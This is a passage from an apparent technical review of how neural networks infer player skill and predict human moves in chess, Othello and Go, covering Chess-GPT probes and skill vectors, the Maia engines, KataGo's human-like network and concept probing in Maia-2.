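
Suppose that strong players find the best move with probability 0.6 and weak players with probability 0.3, and that the two groups are equally large. For an unknown player, the probability that the next move will be the best one is 0.45. Now the player finds two best moves in a row. Strong players do this 36% of the time and weak players 9% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the player is strong with probability

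0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8

and the forecast for the next move rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The expected gain from using 0.54 instead of 0.45 is the KL divergence between the two forecasts:

0.54 ln(0.54/0.45) + 0.46 ln(0.46/0.55) ≈ 0.016 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Other pairs of moves are less informative. If the player finds one best move and misses the other, the forecast barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.46. The average gain over all possible pairs is 0.0076 nats, about a sixth of the 0.046 nats that would be gained by telling the network the player's strength at the start.

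In general, the most a network can still gain from information about the player is the mutual information between the player and the next move, given what it has already seen:

I(player; next move | position and earlier moves)

This is above zero whenever the evidence so far fits several kinds of player who would act differently. In the example, it is 0.029 nats after the player has found the best move twice. Over 20 moves, a strong player will typically find the best move 12 times. The odds that the player is strong are then about 47 to 1, and only 0.004 nats remain. A network that makes this inference can therefore eventually predict almost as well as one given the player's strength as an input.

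Training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to infer skill, though. Inferring skill reduces the prediction loss by only a few hundredths of a nat per move, much less than learning how the pieces move does, and a small network might never learn to do it.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) inferred skill explicitly in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*. They divided Lichess games into seven rating levels and trained a simple model on each to predict a move from the previous four. They then assigned each new game to the level whose model gave its moves the highest probability. If all seven levels are equally common, this is also the most probable level under Bayes' rule.

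From the first 16 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), the method picked the right level 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. With 100 half-moves, its accuracy fell to 26.8%. Extra moves should not make good models less accurate, so the drop suggests that these models describe the later game badly. They have no representation of the board, and in the middle of a game the last four moves are a poor guide to the next one. The early success is probably due in large part to openings, since beginners and experts choose different ones. A game record can therefore contain evidence of skill other than the quality of the moves.

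### The skill estimate in Chess-GPT

The best-known evidence that a network infers a player's skill unprompted comes from Karvonen's Chess-GPT, which was trained on 16 million Lichess games without seeing the players' ratings. Karvonen trained an 8-layer version with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer version with 50 million, and both make legal moves more than 99% of the time. In a sample of 100 of Chess-GPT's games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so it was not reproducing memorized games.

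Karvonen first fitted a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. But most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a crude guess would be close. He therefore switched to distinguishing players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained copies.

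For the larger network, training cut the probe's error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%. But the task leaves out players rated between 1550 and 2050, so the probe would do worse at judging an ordinary player's skill.

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen built a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by low-rated players. He then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector while the network played Stockfish, a strong chess program, at its lowest level (roughly 1300 Elo). In half of the tests, the game began with 20 random moves. The table gives the network's score as a percentage of the available points.

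| Network and start of the game | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The larger network lost most of its score after the random start, and the skill vector restored about half of the loss. Karvonen's explanation, which he also gives in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, is that people who open a game with 20 random moves are probably weak. A network that predicts the next move well should then predict weak moves, even if it can find better ones, and this network was not trained to win. To check this, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

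In games with a normal start, adding the vector helped only a little. Karvonen suggests that there was less room to improve because the players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, above the network's own ability. If so, the network was already using nearly all its skill when it predicted a typical player's moves.

### The player or the quality of the moves

The probe classified the player as weak after the 20 random moves, though no weak player had made them. A sound inference about the player's skill would make the same mistake, because such moves came from weak players in the training data. The error therefore doesn't show that the probe detects the quality of the moves rather than the skill of the player.

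In the worked example, an accurate tally of past move quality is also an estimate of the player's strength, because the numbers of best moves and misses contain everything the record reveals about that strength. The tally would be a player model in a useful sense only if it affected the network's predictions. A network could encode that someone has just blundered without predicting that the same person will blunder again.

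The probe might also be picking up the opponent's skill. Lichess usually pairs people with similar ratings, so Black's moves are good evidence of White's strength, and a probe trained on White's rating could succeed by reading a single estimate of the whole game's level. Testing the probe on games between players of very different strength would settle this, since a network that tracks individuals would need a separate estimate for each player.

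Karvonen could read skill most accurately from the final layer, but the board most accurately from layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one. He suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it selects. But the final layer also contains the network's move prediction, and a poor predicted move suggests a weak player. A probe there could therefore detect the effects of a skill estimate, or of many smaller judgments about the position, without detecting the estimate itself.

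### Othello games with and without players

Othello allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have trained the same network on games with and without real players. Players place discs on a board and flip any enemy discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of their network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games between people.

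In the random Othello games, every legal move is equally likely regardless of earlier moves, so the mutual information between the player and the next move is zero and there is no player to infer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how a network trained on such games learns to give all legal moves equal probability. The version trained on championship games had to predict the moves of people trying to win, so a model of the player could have helped it.

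That version learned the board less well. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the version trained on random games, and Li and colleagues' best probes misclassified 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7%. Karvonen suspected that there were too few championship games. His chess results support this, since Chess-GPT learned to represent the board accurately from more than a hundred times as many human games.

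Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello networks allow the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position. The network trained on random games mostly did, while the one trained on championship games usually did not, which is an error under the rules of Othello. Poor tracking of the board is a more likely explanation than inference about the players, because when Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to continue from moves they had not chosen, the championship network failed at once and the other played almost perfectly. Such inference might partly justify different continuations in a network that predicts people, since different routes to a position can be evidence of different players.

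With enough human games, the confusion seems to go away. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a chess network on 94 million Lichess games and compared its activations for positions that games had reached by different routes. Activations for the same position were much more alike than those for random pairs, by more than five standard deviations in some of the deepest layers. The activations could still carry a skill estimate, because two lists of 768 numbers can be very similar overall and still differ along the direction that a skill probe reads.

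Unlike these comparisons, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) tested for a player directly, using simulated players. Baldwin generated 5 million Othello games, each with one of four player types that favored different corners of the board. Players made their preferred move 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. The network trained on these games soon learned the preference and, within the first few moves, predicted moves toward that player's preferred corner.

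A linear probe identified the player type with 99% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 93% when Baldwin fitted it to a network trained on ordinary random games. Although nothing in that network's training rewarded inferring a player, it represented the board accurately, and a cluster of discs in one corner indicates the player type.

The baseline in the chess experiment has a serious problem because an untrained network has no clear representation of the board, while Chess-GPT does. After 25 turns, the arrangement of the pieces may itself indicate how strong the players are, so some of the improvement from 69.3% to 90.5% could come from learning the board rather than estimating skill.

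A better baseline would be a chess network that tracks the board but has only seen random games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained several such networks, on as many as 10 million random games, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. If a skill probe reached 85% accuracy on one of them, Karvonen's result would be much less convincing, while accuracy near 70% would confirm it.

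### What the interventions add

The skill vector is better evidence than the probe because it changed how the network played. The drop in score after subtracting it is weak evidence on its own, since many kinds of damage make a chess program worse. Karvonen used only interventions that left at least 98% of moves legal, but a network can play badly while making legal moves. Damage is a much less likely explanation for the improvement after adding the vector.

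Arbitrary changes to a network's activations may have almost no effect, even when they are as large as changes that alter its output. When Davis and colleagues added random vectors to their chess network's activations, its top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for equally long vectors from a board probe.

A random vector is a weak control, however. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a stronger one, from a chess network with 270 million parameters. The experiment tested a direction for absolute pins, in which a piece may not move because doing so would expose its king. Changing the activations along this direction altered the network's evaluation of the position. But changing them along a direction for a broader concept, a king in line with a long-range enemy piece, altered it more, although the two directions were almost at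 right angles. A large effect therefore does not by itself show that the network relies on the concept a direction was meant to capture.

Something other than skill could also explain these results. Strong and weak players reach different positions, so the average difference between their games includes more than skill. After a random start, the vector may have helped partly by making the input to the later layers more like that of an ordinary game. The gains from a normal start, 2.7 and 5.2 points, are harder to explain this way, but they are small.

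A more direct test would check whether adding the vector makes the network better at predicting strong players' moves and worse at predicting weak players' moves, as it should if the vector represents the player's strength. Karvonen measured only the network's results against Stockfish, which would also improve if the vector simply made the network favor good moves.

Balogh and Jelasity give another reason for caution. They played against 24 chess networks and tried to force illegal replies. One of their methods chose the moves that made a board probe least accurate, on the theory that a network that represents the board wrongly will make mistakes. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this method forced an illegal move in 54% of games, and random moves did so in 67%. They concluded that in most of their networks, the board state that the probe reads plays no causal role in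 predicting the next move.

This seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed Chess-GPT's moves by editing its internal board. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller network, he succeeded 85.5% of the time at layer 5 but only 42.5% at layer 8, the last. By then the network has already done most of the computation that uses the board. The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that the network uses skill to choose moves. However, Karvonen also added the skill vector in earlier layers, across about the last third of the larger network.

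Later work with Chess-GPT fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained ten copies of the larger network, each on the games of a single grandmaster. Each collection had only about 1,200 to 11,000 games, yet every copy played better than the original. If Chess-GPT normally plays below its ability because it predicts average players, a little training on grandmasters' games might be enough to change which players it predicts. But the copies may also have learned to play better from the new games.

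### Past moves when the ratings are known

If earlier moves revealed only skill, they would hardly help a network that already had the ratings. Monroe and colleagues tested this with a small version of Maia-3, their network for predicting human moves. They gave it both players' ratings and the current position, and varied the number of past positions they included.

The network's move-matching accuracy was 54.0% with no past positions and 55.4% with either seven or 31, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. The gain of 1.4 points is almost as large as the gain from making the network 16 times bigger, and it shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues think the past positions probably help by providing information about the player, especially for weaker players, whose moves are less consistent.

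Such information could add to a rating, which is an average over many games. A player may be tired today, reckless, or weak in one type of position. But a lasting trait should show more clearly as the game goes on. Seven past positions cover three moves by the player whose turn it is, and 31 cover fifteen. In the worked example, three moves are worth 0.011 nats on average and fifteen are worth 0.031, nearly three times as much. The extra twelve moves gave the network no measurable benefit. Either it was too small to use them, or most of the benefit of seeing past moves comes from things that change within a few moves.

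A player's recent moves can reveal a plan, since someone who has just moved two pieces toward the enemy king will probably bring a third. These moves also show where the player's attention is, and weaker players may be more likely to carry on with an attack and overlook a threat elsewhere.

Part of the gain may come from information about the game rather than the player. This network's input lists the pieces on each square but omits some facts that the rules depend on, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. Past positions can supply some of these facts. The effect is probably small, because such facts seldom matter, and it would not obviously be larger for weak players.

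Taking the past positions from a different part of the game would help separate these explanations. If the network received seven opening positions when predicting move 30, they could still provide some information about a lasting trait, but almost none about the player's current plan.

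## Engines trained to predict human moves and mistakes

Chess-GPT had to infer a player's strength from the moves. The Maia engines are instead given this information, either through a separate network trained for each skill level or through a single network that takes both players' ratings as input.

### Nine networks for nine levels

Before Maia, programmers usually made weaker chess opponents by handicapping strong engines, for example by limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search. Such a program loses to ordinary players, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to know whether it also makes the same moves they do. They built nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set contained about 500,000 positions from Lichess games between players in that band.

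Stockfish, limited to various depths, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players, so limiting its depth does not make it play like a weaker human. The strongest version of Leela matched 46%, and no version matched moves much more often at one skill level than at the others.

Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but was trained on human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine copies, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Each copy receives the current position and the previous 12 half-moves, and predicts the move it assigns the highest probability. Including the earlier moves raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Adding a small tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, presumably because search favors good moves that the players would have missed.

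At their best, the networks matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give the rounded figures people usually quote, which are up to 53% for Maia, around 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Each Maia network was most accurate at or slightly above the rating band it had trained on. The network trained on 1900-rated players matched only 46% of 1100-rated players' moves, while the one trained on 1100-rated players matched over 50% of them.

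This surprised the researchers. As University of Toronto CSSLab (2020) explains, weaker players might have made the same good moves as stronger ones, with more random blunders mixed in. Those blunders would have been unpredictable, so every network would have matched the strongest players' moves best, as Stockfish did. The Maia results show instead that 1100-rated players have a style of their own.

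The Maia networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 still predicted the same move in 65% of positions, and networks for closer levels agreed in up to 79%. Most of what a Maia network learns about people therefore applies to players of very different strength.

### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake, but not which one. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance from how often people had won from positions that Stockfish evaluated similarly.

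The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The best network, based on AlphaZero's design, was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board. Its accuracy rose to 71.7% when it was also given information such as the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and Stockfish's evaluation. Its improvement over guessing therefore came mostly from recognizing positions in which people blunder, and much less from information about the players and their clocks.

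These figures would be less impressive in a real game, where blunders are much rarer. If one move in ten were a blunder and the network classified both blunders and other moves with 71.7% accuracy, only 22% of the moves it flagged as blunders would actually be blunders.

A second task used positions that had occurred more than ten times. The network had to predict whether more than 10% of the people who reached a position had blundered there. It was right 76.9% of the time, perhaps because grouping many decisions averages out some of their randomness. But nearly all of these positions came from the beginning or end of a game, since positions in the middle rarely recur.

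### One network for every rating

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions can change erratically from one rating level to the next, which is rarely how people improve. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 will find the right move, players rated 1400 will miss it and players rated 1500 will find it again.

*Maia-2* replaces the original Maia's separate networks for different rating levels with a single network. For each rating band, it learns a *skill embedding*, a list of 128 numbers that represents players at that level. All players above 2000 share one embedding. The network first analyzes the board without using the players' ratings. It then combines features of the position through *attention*, a calculation that sets the weight of each feature, partly based on both players' embeddings. A feature can therefore affect the predicted move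 much more for a strong player than for a beginner.

The researchers trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games, which typically allow each player 8 to 15 minutes. They deliberately included many games between players of unequal strength, which had been left out of the original Maia's training data. Maia-2's input, unlike Maia's, doesn't include earlier moves. On positions from the 2020 tests, its average accuracy over three rating groups was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. A version limited to Maia's training data reached 52.7%, so most of the improvement came from the new design.

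Accuracy counts only the top prediction. A network that gives the human move a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99. *Perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits, takes the probabilities into account. A perplexity of 4 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, and the best of three Maia networks had 4.67, a difference in average loss of about 0.2 bits per move.

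The old Maia networks look less clearly specialized when measured by perplexity. The network for 1900 had a lower perplexity than the one for 1100 even on players below 1600, although the 1100 network was more accurate on such players. The two comparisons used different positions, but they suggest that a network can be better at predicting the top move for a skill level without assigning better probabilities.

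The researchers use *coherence* to mean that predictions change sensibly as the rating rises, and they measured it in two ways. A network treats a position "monotonically" if the probability it assigns to the correct move rises with every increase in rating. Maia-2 did this in 27% of positions and the Maia networks in 1%. A network's treatment is "transitional" if it predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the correct move at every higher rating. Maia-2 did this in about 22% of positions and the Maia networks in about 17%.

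In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia-2 gives the mating move a probability of 0.22 for a player rated 1100, rising steadily to 0.45 for a player rated 1900. The mate is its top prediction only for players rated 1500 or higher. The older network for players rated 1100 finds the mate, but the one for 1700 misses it.

Neither measure checks the predictions against what people at each level played. In the puzzle, the probability rises by 23 percentage points over eight steps, or about 3 points per step. Because the nine networks were trained separately, errors of a few points in each could break this pattern even if none of them was badly wrong about its players. The 1% figure may therefore mostly reflect small training errors. Some exceptions may also be real, if beginners play the right move for a bad reason and somewhat better players consider it but reject it.

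Maia-2's predictions also depend more on the rating of the player to move than on the opponent's. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

### Squares as tokens

Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 as a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into units called tokens and uses attention to let each token gather information from the others. The tokens in Allie, another transformer, are the moves of the game, while those in Maia-3 are the 64 squares of the board. Each square's token records which piece stands there now and which stood there in the seven previous positions.

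How the pieces move determines which squares are relevant to each other. A bishop in one corner of the board, for example, can attack the opposite corner even though the two are far apart. Maia-3 accounts for this with *geometric attention bias*. In each layer, the network compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses it to blend a set of learned patterns into one number for every pair of squares. It then adds these numbers to its ordinary attention scores. In one example from the paper, White has a rook on c1. The ordinary scores highlight important pieces, the geometric ones highlight squares a rook's move away, and the combined scores highlight a Black knight on c5.

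To test the idea, Monroe and colleagues trained small versions of the model with simpler ways of representing position. These matched about 54.7% of human moves, while the version with geometric attention bias matched 55.4%.

Maia-3 also represents ratings differently. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them to represent any rating k in between:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × e(weak) + (k/5000) × e(strong)

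A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Every rating therefore has its own representation, whereas Maia-2 cannot distinguish a player rated 2100 from one rated 2700. Maia-2 was designed without numerical ratings as input because people's play does not change in proportion to their rating. But in Maia-3 only the input changes in proportion to the rating, and the later layers can respond to it in more complicated ways. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers an engine for any rating from 600 to 2600.

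### Results on a common test

Monroe and colleagues compared the engines on a test set that Zhang and colleagues had assembled for Allie. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points.

| Network | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
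| Allie without search | 355 million | yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the closest rating band | 92 million in total | no | 51.6% |

The test contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. It leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and everything after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, when moves become erratic. Including the opening moves would probably raise the scores, while including the low-time moves would probably lower them.

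The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older engines. Maia-2 trained on rapid games, and a player rated 1800 in rapid on Lichess is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. The table lists the original Maia as an engine that isn't given earlier moves, though its designers had found that including them added about 3 points. GPT-3.5's lead over both may also come partly from seeing the whole game. But earlier moves cannot explain all of Maia-3's progress. They added only 1.4 points to its small version, while the medium version beats Maia-2 by 4.6 points with the same number of parameters.

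### How predictable people are

No network could reach 100% accuracy, because the same person may choose a different move in the same position. The highest possible accuracy is the average probability of the most likely move, which depends on the information the network has about the player. In the queen-trap position, where 60 of 100 people captured the pawn, always predicting a capture is right 60% of the time, and no other rule does better without more information. If the network is given each player's strength, it can predict a capture for the weak players and a retreat for the strong ones. It is then correct for 45 of the 50 weak players and 35 of the 50 strong ones, or 80% overall.

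Accuracy also depends on the kind of move. Allie matched 87% of pawn promotions and 74% of castling moves, compared with 56% of all moves. Its predictions became more accurate as games went on.

Monroe and colleagues think prediction accuracy for weak and average players, at around 50%, is already near its limit. They distinguish randomness in the moves themselves, which no network can remove, from uncertainty that a better network could reduce. Making Maia-3 larger improved its predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. This suggests that strong players' moves are more consistent than weak players' moves but harder to model.

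That evidence shows only that larger networks gain little from the same information. Other information, such as the player's earlier games, could still improve predictions. Estimating the ceiling directly would require positions that many players of the same rating have faced, and these occur mostly in openings and simple endings.

Elite players' moves can be predicted more accurately than Maia-3 predicts them. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used Stockfish to evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

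Carlson also trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% above 3000. They helped most when Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the human had avoided it. These players had apparently calculated further than the network, which does not search. The results do not show at what rating calculation starts to matter, because Carlson did not run Stockfish on the blitz positions of players below 2800.

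High ratings are also an unreliable sign that a player is human. Bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up at least 76% of Carlson's raw data above a rating of 3000. Carlson removed them, but some of the remaining players could still have used an engine undetected, which would make Stockfish's evaluations look more useful for predicting people than they are.

### Good chess and knowledge of people

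People try to play well, so a program that plays well will often choose the same moves. The strongest version of Leela matched 46% of the moves of 1900-rated players without having learned from human games. Most of Maia's 52.9% accuracy on the same players is therefore little evidence that it has learned anything specific to people.

Maia-2 predicts human moves better than Leela does, and the difference is larger for weaker players. In the tests for Maia-2, the best of three Leela versions matched 40.5% of moves by players below 1600, and Maia-2 matched 51.7%. Above 2000, the figures were 48.7% and 53.9%. Learning from human games thus added about 11 percentage points for the weaker group and 5 for the stronger one. Part of that gain may come from predicting which of several equally good moves people prefer, rather than from predicting mistakes.

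A program can also get stronger without getting better at predicting human moves. Facebook AI (2019) tracked how well ELF OpenGo, a Go program in the style of AlphaZero, predicted professionals' moves as it trained. Its accuracy stopped improving in the first 10% of training, but the program kept getting stronger. The early gains in accuracy probably came from learning the basics of good play, which professionals also follow.

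Mistakes seem to offer cleaner evidence, though Maia could predict them without having learned anything about players. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. But Maia does not search, so it might favor a tempting move simply because it also misses the opponent's reply.

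The checkmate puzzle helps to separate these explanations. Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating, and its top choice in this position is the mate when the rating is 1500 or higher. It predicts another move for a player rated 1100 because it has learned that such players often miss the mate, not simply because it is unable to find it.

### Predicting Go moves by rank and year

Researchers have trained Go networks on human games for more than a decade. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games. It predicted 55% of experts' moves, about as many as a strong amateur ranked 6 dan. This figure is similar to those for chess partly by coincidence, since a Go player usually has far more legal moves to choose from.

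KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, gained a separate network trained on human games in July 2024. Users set the rank of the player whose moves it predicts. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows how an early version responded to one position. For a 20-kyu player it predicted J17, which simply follows the opponent's last move. For a 1-dan player it favored H17 or H16, which attack the shape of White's stones. For a 9-dan player it predicted G14, a specific weak point and one of the best moves on the board.

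The network can also imitate professionals from any year back to 1800. *KataGo v1.15.x*, the announcement on a Go forum, describes a sharp change between 2017 and 2018 in the network's predictions for an early corner invasion. Professionals changed their openings in those years, soon after AlphaZero appeared, so the network has learned something about opening fashions as well as skill.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the network to estimate a player's rank. A program could do this by choosing the rank setting that gives the player's moves the highest probability, as Zhong and colleagues did for chess. The developer had not tested this when the network was released, and suspected that very surprising moves should count for less.

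Like Maia, the network predicts without search, so the developers expect it to be less accurate for top players, who read many moves ahead. Carlson tested this by combining its predictions with evaluations from an ordinary KataGo search. The evaluations made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but reduced the prediction loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. The older games are stronger evidence because no Go program could yet beat top professionals, so the players could not have been copying a superhuman engine. The search must have helped by predicting the players' own calculations.

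## How a network plays worse when given a lower rating

In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2 chooses the mate at a rating of 1500 but not at 1100. At 1100, the network might fail to detect the mate, or it might detect it but still give the move a low probability. Jiao and colleagues tried to determine which happens.

### What Maia-2 encodes at each rating

Researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at each of its 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. In 2.28 million positions, the network chose a wrong move at low settings and the best move at all higher ones. The researchers kept the 1.15 million in which its choice at the lowest setting was a blunder.

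They also defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the current board. Most concern a single square, for example whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, danger to the king, and features such as having two bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, the move chosen at high ratings dealt with at least one of these concepts that the move chosen at low ratings did not. For example, the move chosen at low ratings might leave a threatened piece where it was.

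Jiao and colleagues then trained a linear probe for every concept at every rating, after each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks. The probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on, and those trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

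Maia-2's design and training make this stability less surprising. The network analyzes the board before it uses the ratings, and each block adds to the earlier activations instead of replacing them. *Maia-2* also describes training the network to list the legal moves from the same final activations that produce the predicted move. The network therefore has to keep a good deal of information about the board at every rating. One of the 172 concepts, whether a player can capture the enemy queen, depends on which moves are legal.

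Jiao and colleagues do not report probe accuracy for an untrained network or for Maia-2's activations before the ratings enter. Probing those earlier activations would show whether the blocks do anything with these concepts or simply pass them along. Probe accuracy alone also does not show that Maia-2 uses the concepts, since probes in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reliably recovered a linguistic property that could not help with the networks' task.

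In the original tests of Maia-2, probes could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher ratings, while their accuracy on simple facts, such as whether a player had two bishops, stayed flat. The abstract of *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports a similar increase for many concepts in networks trained to imitate different skill levels. That result may not apply to Maia-2, which uses one set of weights for players of all ratings, because a network trained only on novices' games might never learn what novices miss. At low ratings, Maia-2 seems to keep the basic facts about the board but lose some of the judgment built on them.

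### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose the best move. An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose that in the queen-trap position, Maia-2's final activations include two numbers. The first is 1 at every rating and records that the trap exists. The second reflects how much the attention layers let the trap influence the move, and is 0.2 at a low rating and 0.9 at a high one. The output layer computes

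2 × (second number) − 1

and retreats the queen if the result is positive. The result is −0.6 at the low rating, so the network captures the pawn and blunders. At the high rating it is 0.8, and the queen retreats. A probe that reads the first number detects the trap at both ratings. If someone retrains the output layer to compute (first number) − 0.5, the queen retreats at both.

Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a separate version to choose the best move at every rating.

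They also changed the activations themselves, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned collection. They found the features most closely associated with a concept, made them 2 to 20 times stronger, and put the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table gives the percentage of new positions in which the network then chose the best move.

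| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The first column partly reflects how Jiao and colleagues chose the positions. They kept only positions in which the unchanged network blundered at the lowest setting, so it is wrong every time at that setting. The 14.4% combines the lowest setting with the next one up. If the two count equally, the network must be right about 29% of the time at the higher setting.

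Retraining nearly removed the difference between ratings and made the remaining errors less serious. At the settings where Maia-2 had originally chosen a wrong move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

Jiao and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the retrained layer learned new chess instead of revealing what was already there. First, a linear layer can only reweight the information it receives. Second, when they applied each retrained layer to positions chosen for other concepts, most of the gain disappeared, and from 1200 upward these layers did worse than the original on average, so they had not become better at chess in general. Third, when they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, accuracy below 1200 still rose to 80.0%.

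Those checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. Each layer was trained and tested on positions in which one known concept mattered and the best move dealt with it. If the concept is an underdefended piece on e5, the best move is usually to capture on e5. A layer could score well by favoring every capture on that square, whatever the rating. Such a layer would do badly on other concepts and transfer easily between ratings, and the trained layers did both. Some of the 82.8% may therefore come from the hint given by the choice of positions. Retraining only the layer's constant terms, which favor the same moves in every position, would help measure how much.

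Amplifying features also gives the network a hint, since the researchers chose features for a concept they knew was relevant, but it does not train the network on the answers. At ratings below 1200, amplifying the concept features raised accuracy by 28 points, compared with about 2 for random features tuned in the same way. The probes remained about as accurate as before, so the intervention had probably changed how the network used the concept. Although the 28-point gain is smaller than the gain from the other method, it is better evidence that Maia-2 has knowledge at low ratings that it does not use to choose moves.

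The choice of positions also limits the conclusion. Maia-2 finds the best move in all of them at its highest rating, so its weights must contain whatever is needed to find it. The experiment does not test blunders that Maia-2 predicts at every rating, which may occur because the network lacks the relevant knowledge. But if a low rating did erase simple concepts, the loss should have been easiest to detect in these positions.

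None of this shows where in the network the rating takes effect, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example, the blunder begins in the attention layers, but changing the output layer corrects it. In Maia-2, too, the rating must take effect before the output layer, because that layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating directly.

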